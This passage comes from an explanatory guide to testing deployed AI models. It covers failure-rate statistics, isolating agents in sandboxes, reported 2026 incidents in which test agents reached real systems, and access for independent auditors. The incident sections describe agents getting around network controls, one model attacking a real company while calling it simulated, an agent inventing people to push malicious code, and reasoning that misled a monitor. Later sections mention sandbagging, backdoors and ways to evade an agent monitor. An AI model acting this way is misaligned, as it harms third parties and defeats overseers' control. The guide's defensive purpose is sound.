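$$(1-p)^{600}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/600}\approx 0.5\%.$$

The bank can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. At 10,000 requests a day, that still allows 50 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, but the test can't show it. After $n$ trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so the bank would need about 30,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure a day. IMDA's minimum of 50 prompts for a narrow topic gives a limit of about 6%. That many prompts is enough to find a common fault,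 but the limit is far too high for an error that could cost a customer their savings.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 600 trials consist of 60 questions asked ten times each, and the assistant nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, the bank learns little more than it would from 60 trials, and the limit is close to 5%. Repeating questions helps find unstable answers, but it can't replace testing new questions.

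The trials must also resemble real use. The overall failure rate is an average over the different kinds of request,

$$p=\sum_g w_g\,p_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of requests in group $g$ and $p_g$ is the failure rate in that group. Suppose 98% of requests are short questions, on which the assistant fails 0.1% of the time, and 2% are long, distressed messages about fraud, on which it fails 10% of the time. The overall rate is 0.3%, or about 30 failures in 10,000 requests, and 20 of those 30 affect people reporting fraud. If the bank tests only short questions, it has a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 600 trials. It could then announce a limit of 0.5% that says nothing about the customers in most danger.

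A random sample of 600 recent chats would include only about 12 distressed messages. The bank therefore needs two sets of tests. One is a random sample, which estimates how often the assistant fails in ordinary use. The other contains several hundred fraud reports and similar cases, far more than a random sample would include, and has its own pass mark. A combined score would not show how well the assistant serves either group of customers.

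## Isolated environments for running the tests

The bank can use an ordinary office computer to test an assistant that only answers questions. If the assistant misstates a fee or gives a harmful answer, the output goes into a results file and does no damage unless somebody acts on it. The bank mainly has to protect any real customer chats in the test set. An assistant that can also freeze cards needs some isolation. A model that writes and runs its own code needs the most, because code can delete files, read passwords or contact other computers, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

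An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Suppose the hospital's finance office adapts an open model into an accounting agent. It reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders, records them in the ledger and tells the hospital's bank to pay. Testing it on the real accounts could send money to the wrong company, so the hospital tests it with a copy of the ledger and a simulated bank.

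### Tools, host and network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes free software for building isolated test environments. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes: the tools the model has, the protection of the host (the machine that runs the sandbox), and the network connections the sandbox allows.

The easiest way to limit tools is to leave out any the task doesn't need. The accounting agent needs to read invoices, look up orders, write ledger entries and request payments. It doesn't need a command line, which would let it do far more. The payment tool can also reject any payment over £10,000 that lacks a manager's approval.

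The hospital also has to know where each tool runs. In Inspect, AISI's framework for testing models, a tool's own code runs in the main testing program, and only the work it explicitly sends to the sandbox runs there. *Sandboxing*, Inspect's documentation on this, warns that a custom tool may therefore reach the internet even when the sandbox can't. Web search and other tools that run on a model provider's servers pose the same problem. *Isolation Levels*, a guide from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, advises testers to treat such tools as network access.

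To protect the host, testers usually choose between containers and virtual machines. A container gives programs their own set of files and hides the host's other programs from them. It starts quickly and protects well against accidents. For example, an agent that deletes every file it can find will delete only the container's files. But a container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so code inside it could exploit a serious kernel flaw to take over the whole machine.

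A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to get through another barrier to reach the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each coding agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine designed for this purpose. According to a guide from the University of Cambridge, such an agent can't reach the host's other programs, files outside the project, or any passwords the user hasn't passed in.

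Neither kind of barrier protects anything the testers share with the agent. If they give the agent write access to a folder on the host, it could change the settings for later tests and grant itself more access. Inspect blocks such write access in its Docker sandboxes unless the tester overrides this.

Stronger isolation has drawbacks. None of the hardened options on METR's platform gives the sandbox a graphics processor, though this matters less because the model runs outside the sandbox and only its commands run inside. One of METR's locked-down virtual machines records every program that starts, which slows it down. In a test on half a processor, it could start about 35 programs a second one after another, compared with about 410 without the recording. The hospital's agent has four narrow tools and no command line, so a container on a machine that holds nothing else of value is probably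 enough. An agent that writes code should have a virtual machine.

The safest network setting blocks everything except what the test needs. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a default that lets a sandbox reach its companion containers and an address-lookup service, but not the internet. Testers can allow named websites, but an agent may be able to send data to any site it can reach. The accounting agent only needs the simulated bank, so the hospital should allow no outside sites.

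A tester can easily give the sandbox internet access by accident. Inspect's Docker sandbox has no network access by default. But if the hospital writes its own settings file to add the simulated bank, that file completely replaces Inspect's settings, and Docker's own default allows internet connections. The hospital should put the agent and the simulated bank on a network marked as internal. Before each round of tests, it should also try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails.

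Even perfect isolation limits only "where the agent can go, not what it does", as METR puts it. For high-risk tests, METR recommends having a person review the agent's actions as they happen.

### One test run

AISI's *Inspect* divides an evaluation into a dataset of test cases, a solver that has the model work on each case, and a scorer that marks the result. AISI also offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but the hospital has to write the test cases for its own invoices.

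In one case, the agent has to process a week's 40 invoices. It should pay 36 of them, totalling £61,250, and hold the other four: a duplicate, one with no matching order, one over the limit without approval, and one whose bank account differs from the supplier's usual one. The instructions tell the agent to use only the tools provided, and to stop and report any invoice it can't process.

Inspect creates a new sandbox for each case, copies in the files and runs a set-up script. The agent's changes don't carry over between cases, so a mistake in one case can't cause a failure in the next.

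The copied ledger keeps the real amounts, dates and untidiness, but the hospital replaces the names and account numbers with invented ones. It gives the invented suppliers web addresses ending in ".example", which no real company can register. The agent's password for the simulated bank works nowhere else. If the hospital rents access to a model, Inspect keeps the access key outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read it.

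The agent then starts work. When it asks to look up an order, Inspect runs the lookup in the sandbox and returns the result, and the agent decides what to do next. This continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or steps. The simulated bank runs in a separate container and keeps its own record of payments. To imitate a common fault in real systems, it accepts one payment of £2,880 but doesn't send a confirmation. The agent should check whether the payment went through before trying again.

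Inspect logs the conversation, including each tool request and its result, and has a viewer for reading the log. Suppose the agent's final message reports 36 payments and four invoices on hold, and the ledger matches. The simulated bank's record shows 37 payments totalling £64,130, because the agent sent the unconfirmed payment twice and recorded it once. A scorer that read only the final message or the ledger would pass this run, so the hospital's scorer compares the bank's record with the list of correct payments. The record and the list must be stored where the agent can't change them, and the agent must not be able to read the list.

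The scorer can have bugs too. By default, Inspect keeps only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and may give no error when it drops the rest. A scorer that prints a very long payment record could therefore miss the first payments. AISI recommends writing long output to a file and reading the file instead.

When the run ends, Inspect deletes the sandbox and keeps the log. A tester who wants to investigate a failure can set Inspect to keep the sandbox too. The hospital then repeats the case, perhaps 20 times, in case the agent pays twice only occasionally.

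### Test agents that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents under test had acted on real outside systems. All the tests measured hacking ability, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the most the models could do.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and gave a full account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The July disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 4 August.

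| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during the test | blocked, but the models got around the controls | open by mistake | open on purpose |
| What the organisation blamed | model conduct and missing safeguards | at first mainly the set-up, later model conduct too | model persistence, faulty tasks, open internet access and weak monitoring |
| Main changes | stronger isolation and monitoring of models' reasoning | live blocking and new rules for outside testers | internet access only when justified, and live monitoring |

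OpenAI found that its agents had got stuck on very hard tasks and started looking for the answers elsewhere. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through a channel they had improvised. Some staff had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

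In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. A deployer that tests a model without its prompt and filters may therefore see much worse behaviour than users would, and has to contain it during the test.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. One model recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Another, Claude Mythos 5, maintained that everything was simulated. The third eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

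Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic said it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in its incident, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model's output acknowledged possible harm more often, but the model continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. The revised explanation is more credible because it rests on experiments and is less flattering to the company's product. Anthropic points out that sealing the environment would still probably have prevented all four incidents.

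AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Seventeen of the actions involved Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and the other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on a public website. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

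Some of AISI's tasks were set up wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't solve them within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions, so faulty tasks can't fully explain the behavior. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against real people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed new rules, which apply to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. They must confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and that each task has a solution. Prompts must state which systems the model may use and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have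 internet access" would then be false, and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A monitor must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that exceeds the limits.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

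The hospital's agent is much less likely to break out of a sandbox. It is a weaker model with a few narrow tools, and nobody has asked it to hack anything. A connection left open by mistake, as in Anthropic's tests, is a more realistic danger. Apparently impossible tasks played a part in OpenAI's and AISI's incidents, and the hospital can learn from that too. If an invoice has no matching order, for example, a persistent agent might create one. The hospital should deliberately include such cases in its tests and count stopping to ask for help as a success.

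Open models will also improve. Epoch AI estimated that they lag the leading models in hacking ability by six to seven months. If that holds, by early 2027 anyone might be able to download a model comparable to the leading models of July 2026. A sandbox adequate for this year's starting model may not be adequate for the next one.

### Whether the results hold outside the sandbox

The hospital usually learns more from a failure in a sealed environment than from a pass. An agent that pays the same invoice twice in the simulation could probably do so with real money, but if it handles every invoice correctly, the simulation may have left out the cases it would get wrong.

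People are the hardest part to reproduce. In the finance office, a ward manager might write that a supplier will stop delivering dressings unless the hospital pays today. The hospital can script such messages or have another model play the manager, but the simulated manager may be more patient and write more clearly than a real one. The test also can't show how staff will behave once they are used to the agent. For example, a clerk who checks every payment in the first week may be approving them without reading them by the tenth week.

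Simulated tools also tend to work too well. A real bank has weekends, daily cut-off times and maintenance, and sometimes rejects a payment two days after accepting it. The test revealed the agent's double payment only because someone had made the simulated bank lose a confirmation. The hospital can look through its real bank's error messages from the past year and add the common ones to the simulation.

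Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incident involving Mythos 5 and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, in which case 30% overestimates how often they would take such actions there. But Mythos 5 also called its environment simulated when it was attacking real systems, so the newer models' statements are not very reassuring.

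A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. An agent that guesses somebody is checking its work might hold a questionable invoice that it would otherwise have paid. The hospital can search the logs for remarks about tests, but an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it, because models don't always write down what affects their decisions. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads logs after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

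A more informative test is to change the clues and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The hospital could run the same case with suppliers called "Test Supplier 1" and "Test Supplier 2", and again with believable names and untidy invoices. Suppose the agent pays the invoice with the altered bank account in 4 of 100 runs with the obvious names, and in 15 of 100 with the believable ones. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital should base its plans on the 15% rate, and the rate with real invoices could be even higher.

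The hospital can also measure how believable its test is. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", a measure of how easily test conversations can be told apart from real use. For a simple version, the hospital could show clerks 100 pairs of invoices, each with one real and one invented, and ask which is invented. Guessing would give about 50 right answers. If the clerks get 90 right, they can explain what gave the invented invoices away. A model might still notice patterns that the clerks miss.

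### Realism against containment

Realistic tests often need connections that make the sandbox less secure. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and because agents needed to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but, by its own account, did not reconsider this soon enough as models improved. Anthropic's rules now make a sealed environment the default. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, the company works with the outside tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond what the test allows.

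The conflict is less severe for the hospital, because it can give the agent realistic inputs without letting it affect anything real. For a month, the hospital could give the agent copies of real invoices as they arrive and let it prepare payments that nobody sends, while clerks do the work as usual. The hospital could then compare the agent's payments with the clerks'. Because these invoices contain real people's details, the sandbox and its logs need the same protection as the live accounts. The trial also can't show how the agent responds when the real bank rejects a payment or fails to confirm one.

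Many banks offer a test service that uses the same message formats as the live one but moves no money. To use it, the hospital would need to allow one outside connection, which it can restrict to that service's address, and send invented invoices so that no real details leave the building. Testing against this service would reveal mistakes in the simulated bank, though the test service may also be more reliable than the live one.

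Only a live trial shows how the agent behaves with the real bank. The hospital could begin with payments of up to £200, each approved by a clerk. If it later drops the approvals, it will also need a daily limit, because the agent could repeat a £200 payment 500 times and send £100,000 before anyone arrives in the morning.

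## What independent testers need, and how far to trust their findings

The people who write an organisation's tests usually want the system to pass them. At the bank, the engineers who fine-tuned the customer-service assistant also wrote most of its test cases, and they have a launch date to meet. A third-party tester has no stake in the launch, so it may notice what the engineers overlooked. But the tester can examine only what the bank shows it, and the bank usually chooses the tester, pays it and has a say in what it publishes.

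### What outsiders add

An outside tester helps most by testing differently. For a serious fault to reach customers, both sets of tests have to miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{bank misses})\times P(\text{tester misses}\mid\text{bank misses}).$$

Suppose the bank's own tests miss 20% of serious faults. If an independent tester catches half of those, 10% still get through. A tester who mostly reruns the same public benchmarks might catch only a tenth of them, leaving 18%. The bank could ask the tester to draft a plan before seeing the bank's own, then share its results so the tester can check what hasn't been tested yet.

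Outsiders can also bring knowledge that no engineer at the bank has. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a model trained to answer any request. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The bank could ask debt advisers from a charity to do something similar with questions about missed payments.

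The best recent example of outsiders finding something important is METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the software that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when their work began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run of its most capable models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the company has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again.

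Sometimes reviewing a company's experiments is more useful than repeating them. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, few outsiders had the equipment to do the same. OpenAI instead gave outside reviewers its methods and results, and they spent several weeks suggesting improvements. OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning process in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than an independent repeat would be, because they could not find results that OpenAI's own runs had not produced.

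### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access testers might get into three levels, each adding to the one before. The paper is written for companies that build the most capable models, but the levels also suit a deployer.

| Level | What the tester can do | What the company discloses | What the tester can find |
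|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | send requests, read answers and written reasoning, switch filters off, try earlier checkpoints and a version without safety training | system prompt, tools, broad topics of the training data, the safeguards and how well the filters perform | obvious weaknesses, and abilities that refusals normally hide |
| AL2, grey-box | fine-tune the model on the tester's own data, change how it picks tokens, see token probabilities and the filters' responses | run-time settings and a detailed account of the company's test methods | abilities and harmful behaviour that appear after retraining, with more precise estimates |
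| AL3, white-box | read and change activations, train the model with any loss function, test the filters separately | a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | hidden behaviour that requests alone may never trigger |

Token probabilities are a good example of what deeper access adds. Suppose the bank planted an invented eight-digit account number in its training chats, and the assistant would complete it correctly one time in a thousand. A black-box tester who asks 300 times has only a 26% chance of seeing it happen. A tester with token probabilities can calculate the chance directly:

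$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the opening of the chat and $y$ is the number. This takes one pass through the model. The answer, one in a thousand, is 100,000 times the chance of guessing eight random digits, so the model has clearly memorised something. The method only works for an exact answer that the tester already has in mind. It can't add up every possible wording of bad advice about a loan.

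White-box access matters most for finding deliberately hidden faults. A backdoor may respond only to one odd phrase, which a tester who can only send requests is unlikely to find. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Its activations can sometimes reveal this even when its answers don't.

The levels are Charnock and colleagues' reading of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't define the term. They regard AL1 as the minimum for makers who have signed the code and think the leading companies could offer AL2 now. In January 2026 they knew of no outside tester with white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI's assessment programme of November 2026 now lets an outside company, Goodfire, analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

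### An open starting model and a private adaptation

Anyone can run the white-box tests in the table on an open model without asking its maker. Training data and full test reports are harder to get, because most makers keep them private.

Very little of this openness extends to the bank's assistant. The adapted checkpoint, system prompt, help pages, filters and training chats stay on the bank's servers. Outsiders can try the assistant as customers, but this gives them less access than AL1 because they can't switch off the filters or read the prompt.

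The bank could easily give a tester much more than this. If it used LoRA, everything that fine-tuning changed is in the adapter. An adapter with 40 million parameters takes up about 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The tester can add it to a downloaded copy of the starting model and run both versions side by side, with access to every activation. A frontier company has good commercial reasons not to hand over its weights, but most of the bank's weights are already public. The bank should worry about privacy instead, because the adapter may have memorised customers' details and so needs the same protection as the chats.

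The tester also needs the rest of the system. If the assistant won't discuss mortgages, for example, the tester can't tell without the system prompt whether it is unable to or the bank told it not to. The tester should get the prompt, the retrieval collection, the filter settings, a list of tools and the bank's own test results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that a published assessment disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results. The bank's tester should also include the checkpoint's hash, so that readers can tell which version passed.

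### Agreeing on what to test

No tester can answer a question as broad as "Is the assistant safe?" In September 2026, OpenAI published a document on what it wants outside assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the document starts from safety claims. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, along with the conditions, assumptions and limits that apply. A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately.

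For the bank, one claim might be that the assistant never gives a balance to anyone except the account holder, as long as the customer has logged in through the app. A tester can try to disprove that claim. The condition is also useful because it shows that nobody has tested the assistant on the telephone line.

*OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026) lists OpenAI's four areas for assessment. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent of each for the bank.

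| Area | What assessors would check at OpenAI | What a tester could check at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | whether evidence supports the claims, and whether training rewards deception or evading restrictions | whether the bank followed its own conditions, and whether raters rewarded confident wrong answers |
| Safeguards | whether monitoring works and filters withstand jailbreaks | whether the filters stop requests that get past the assistant |
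| Tests | whether tests for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour are sound | whether the fraud cases resemble real fraud reports |
| Serious incidents | what went wrong, as in the Hugging Face break-in | why the assistant told a customer to ignore a fraud alert |

The bank's engineers may find the third area uncomfortable, but it could be the most valuable. An outsider who reads 100 of the bank's test cases and finds that 30 have wrong expected answers has learned more than an outsider who reruns all 100.

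The document also has seven principles. Assessors and the company should agree on the scope and claims in advance. Access should be proportionate and respect intellectual property, and methods should be transparent. Assessors should be expert and independent, protect confidential information, recommend practical fixes and publish responsibly. These principles are sensible, but they leave the hardest decisions to the company under test. For example, they don't settle what happens when an assessor thinks it needs the training data and the company considers that disproportionate.

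### Enough time to do the work

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Testers have often had far less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 before release. A week is enough to run existing tools and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely enough to build tests for the particular system or to work out whether a strange result is a fault in the model or in the testers' own code.

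Extra information doesn't help much if the tester has no time to read it. Better access can make up for some lost time, since token probabilities give a precise estimate from fewer runs, but it can't replace the days a fraud investigator needs to think of new stories and try them.

Companies object that long tests delay releases and that the model may change during testing. If the bank retrains its assistant halfway through a four-week test, the report will describe a version that customers never use. The bank can avoid this by freezing the checkpoint for those four weeks. If it then fixes faults, the tester should get a few more days to repeat the failed cases and a sample of the passed ones on the new version. A four-week delay could harm a company racing to release a frontier model, but it usually matters little for a bank's chatbot.

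OpenAI's newer assessments avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on a release date. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. That is a large improvement on one week, and it lets the testers look at training as well as the finished model.

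Critics think these assessors still have too little access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce supports the critics on one point, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also promises to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which will let readers judge how much the limits mattered.

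The bank's staff know which complaints keep coming back and which test everyone distrusts, and a tester may need only an hour with each of them to find out.

### Preventing leaks

Giving outsiders deep access also creates risks. A tester might leak a way past the filters or carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues say that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. They argue that ordinary precautions can probably control these risks. A company can keep the weights on its own servers, give testers API access through accounts that expire, log what they open, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. These measures take staff time, which a small deployer may not have.

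The bank needs to keep its customers' data secret, though the starting model's architecture is already public. It is safest for the tester to work on the bank's premises, on a machine with no internet connection, using invented customers wherever possible. The tester's notes also need protection, because a list of 40 messages that make the assistant reveal balances is dangerous until the bank has fixed the fault.

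To avoid a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular, the bank and its tester should also name one person to check the test environment's connections before every run.

### Freedom to publish

A secret assessment can help the bank fix its assistant, but customers have no reason to trust a result they can't see. The tester's contract usually determines how much they will see. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to get written approval before they publish. The excerpts also treat the output of unreleased models, the tester's own work based on that output, and the terms of the contract as confidential. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published reports after going through it. Still, a company with a right of approval can block a report it dislikes without readers finding out.

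The terms of the November 2026 assessments are better. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees said in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

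Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions. It cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although those may be the models outsiders know least about. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group with authority over the company will see what the public version leaves out.

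Even when a company cooperates, redactions can remove much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

A delay before publication is easier to justify. Under OpenAI's principles, companies get time to fix faults first, which is normal practice in computer security. The delay needs a fixed end, so the bank could agree to 60 days, after which the tester may publish even if the bank hasn't finished its fixes. The bank could also reserve the right to remove customers' details and working attacks, and let the tester mark every cut.

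### Who chooses and pays the tester

A tester who depends on the bank for income has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and promises that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive, but paid testers may still hope for another contract. Unpaid testers can have a similar problem, because they need the company to invite them back.

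Transluce isn't taking payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves individual staff, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. There are good reasons for these checks, but a company could use them to keep out a persistent critic. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

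Demand for paid auditors is about to grow. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball describes the accord as self-regulation, with independent audits a central part of it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

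Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the question of who checks the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the concern is reasonable because a title such as "AI auditor" means little if anyone can use it. According to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI supports two California bills, one on independent assessments and the other on standards for auditors.

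The bank can reduce the conflict without waiting for a law. Its risk committee, rather than the team that built the assistant, can hire the tester for a fixed fee, with part of the money due before testing begins. The bank can also change testers every few years. These steps don't make the tester fully independent, but they prevent the people who most want to launch the assistant from punishing the tester for finding a fault.

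### Government testing before release

Government testers don't need fees from the companies they examine. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST. The centre can test their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says developers may also supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

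OpenAI says that testing by the American and British government institutes led to improvements in its systems, including its safeguards against biological misuse. The company has an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, but it also had to admit that outsiders found things to improve.

Independence from companies doesn't guarantee independence from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants American companies to win could be reluctant to publish a bad result about one of them. This is harder to judge because, in September, the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for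 testing AI models remains hidden*.

Government results are useful to the bank mainly for choosing a starting model. CAISI could assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without such an agreement because anyone can download the weights. But its agreements concern national security, and no government institute is likely to check whether the bank's assistant gives the right overdraft fee.

### Protection for testers nobody invited

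Some of the most useful testers will have no contract. A customer might notice that the bank's assistant reveals part of someone else's address, then try a few variations to see how bad the fault is. Those attempts could break the bank's terms of use, and the customer might lose their account or receive a lawyer's letter, so the sensible response would be to say nothing. Even well-intentioned researchers can get into trouble. OpenAI flagged the account of Fraser and colleagues over a handful of benchmark questions.

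*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. It is difficult to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, but clear rules help because they let the company judge what a person did instead of guessing at motives.

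The bank could publish a page that allows anyone to test the assistant with their own account or an invented one. Testers would have to stop as soon as they saw another customer's data, keep no copy of it, report the fault privately and give the bank 60 days to fix it. In return, the bank would promise not to sue them or close their accounts. It can't promise that a prosecutor or an affected customer won't take legal action, so testers would still face some legal risk.

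People who test the open starting model on their own computers need such protection less because they have no account to lose. They still have to follow the licence.

### How much a clean report should reassure

A report with no serious findings can mean that the assistant is safe or that the tester didn't look hard enough. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 30% chance that its assistant has a serious fault. If the tester would catch such a fault with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the fault exists after a clean report is

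$$\frac{0.3(1-d)}{0.3(1-d)+0.7}.$$

If a one-week test through the chat window would catch 30% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance of one from 30% to 23%. If a longer test with the adapter and the fraud team's help would catch 80%, a clean result lowers that chance to 8%. Both reports might contain the same sentence about finding no serious problems. Publishing only that sentence could do harm if it persuaded the bank to drop the limit on card freezes or stop checking conversations.

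Nobody knows the real value of $d$, but the bank can estimate it by planting faults. It could give the tester a copy of the assistant with ten deliberate faults, such as an outdated fee page or a filter that ignores Vietnamese, without revealing what they are. If the tester finds four, the bank shouldn't treat the absence of other findings as strong evidence that there are no other faults. Ten faults give only a rough estimate, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but the exercise is still more informative than the tester's reputation.

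The bank could also mislead people by hiring several testers and publishing the best report. Suppose five testers work independently and each has a 50% chance of missing a particular fault. The chance that at least one of them misses it is

$$1-0.5^5\approx 97\%.$$

If a bank hired several testers and published only the most favorable report, it would almost always have a clean one to show. To prevent this, the bank can name every tester it hires before the work starts and say afterwards which of them have reported. If it names five testers and publishes one report, customers can ask about the other four.

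## Programmes that pair deployers with outside testers

A bank that wants an independent test has to find a tester, and it may never have hired one for AI before. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox introduces deployers to testers and publishes an account of each test. IMDA, the regulator that wrote the Starter Kit, runs the sandbox with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The deployer and the tester use their own computers, and the foundation says that taking part doesn't earn an application regulatory approval.

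### Joining and finding a tester

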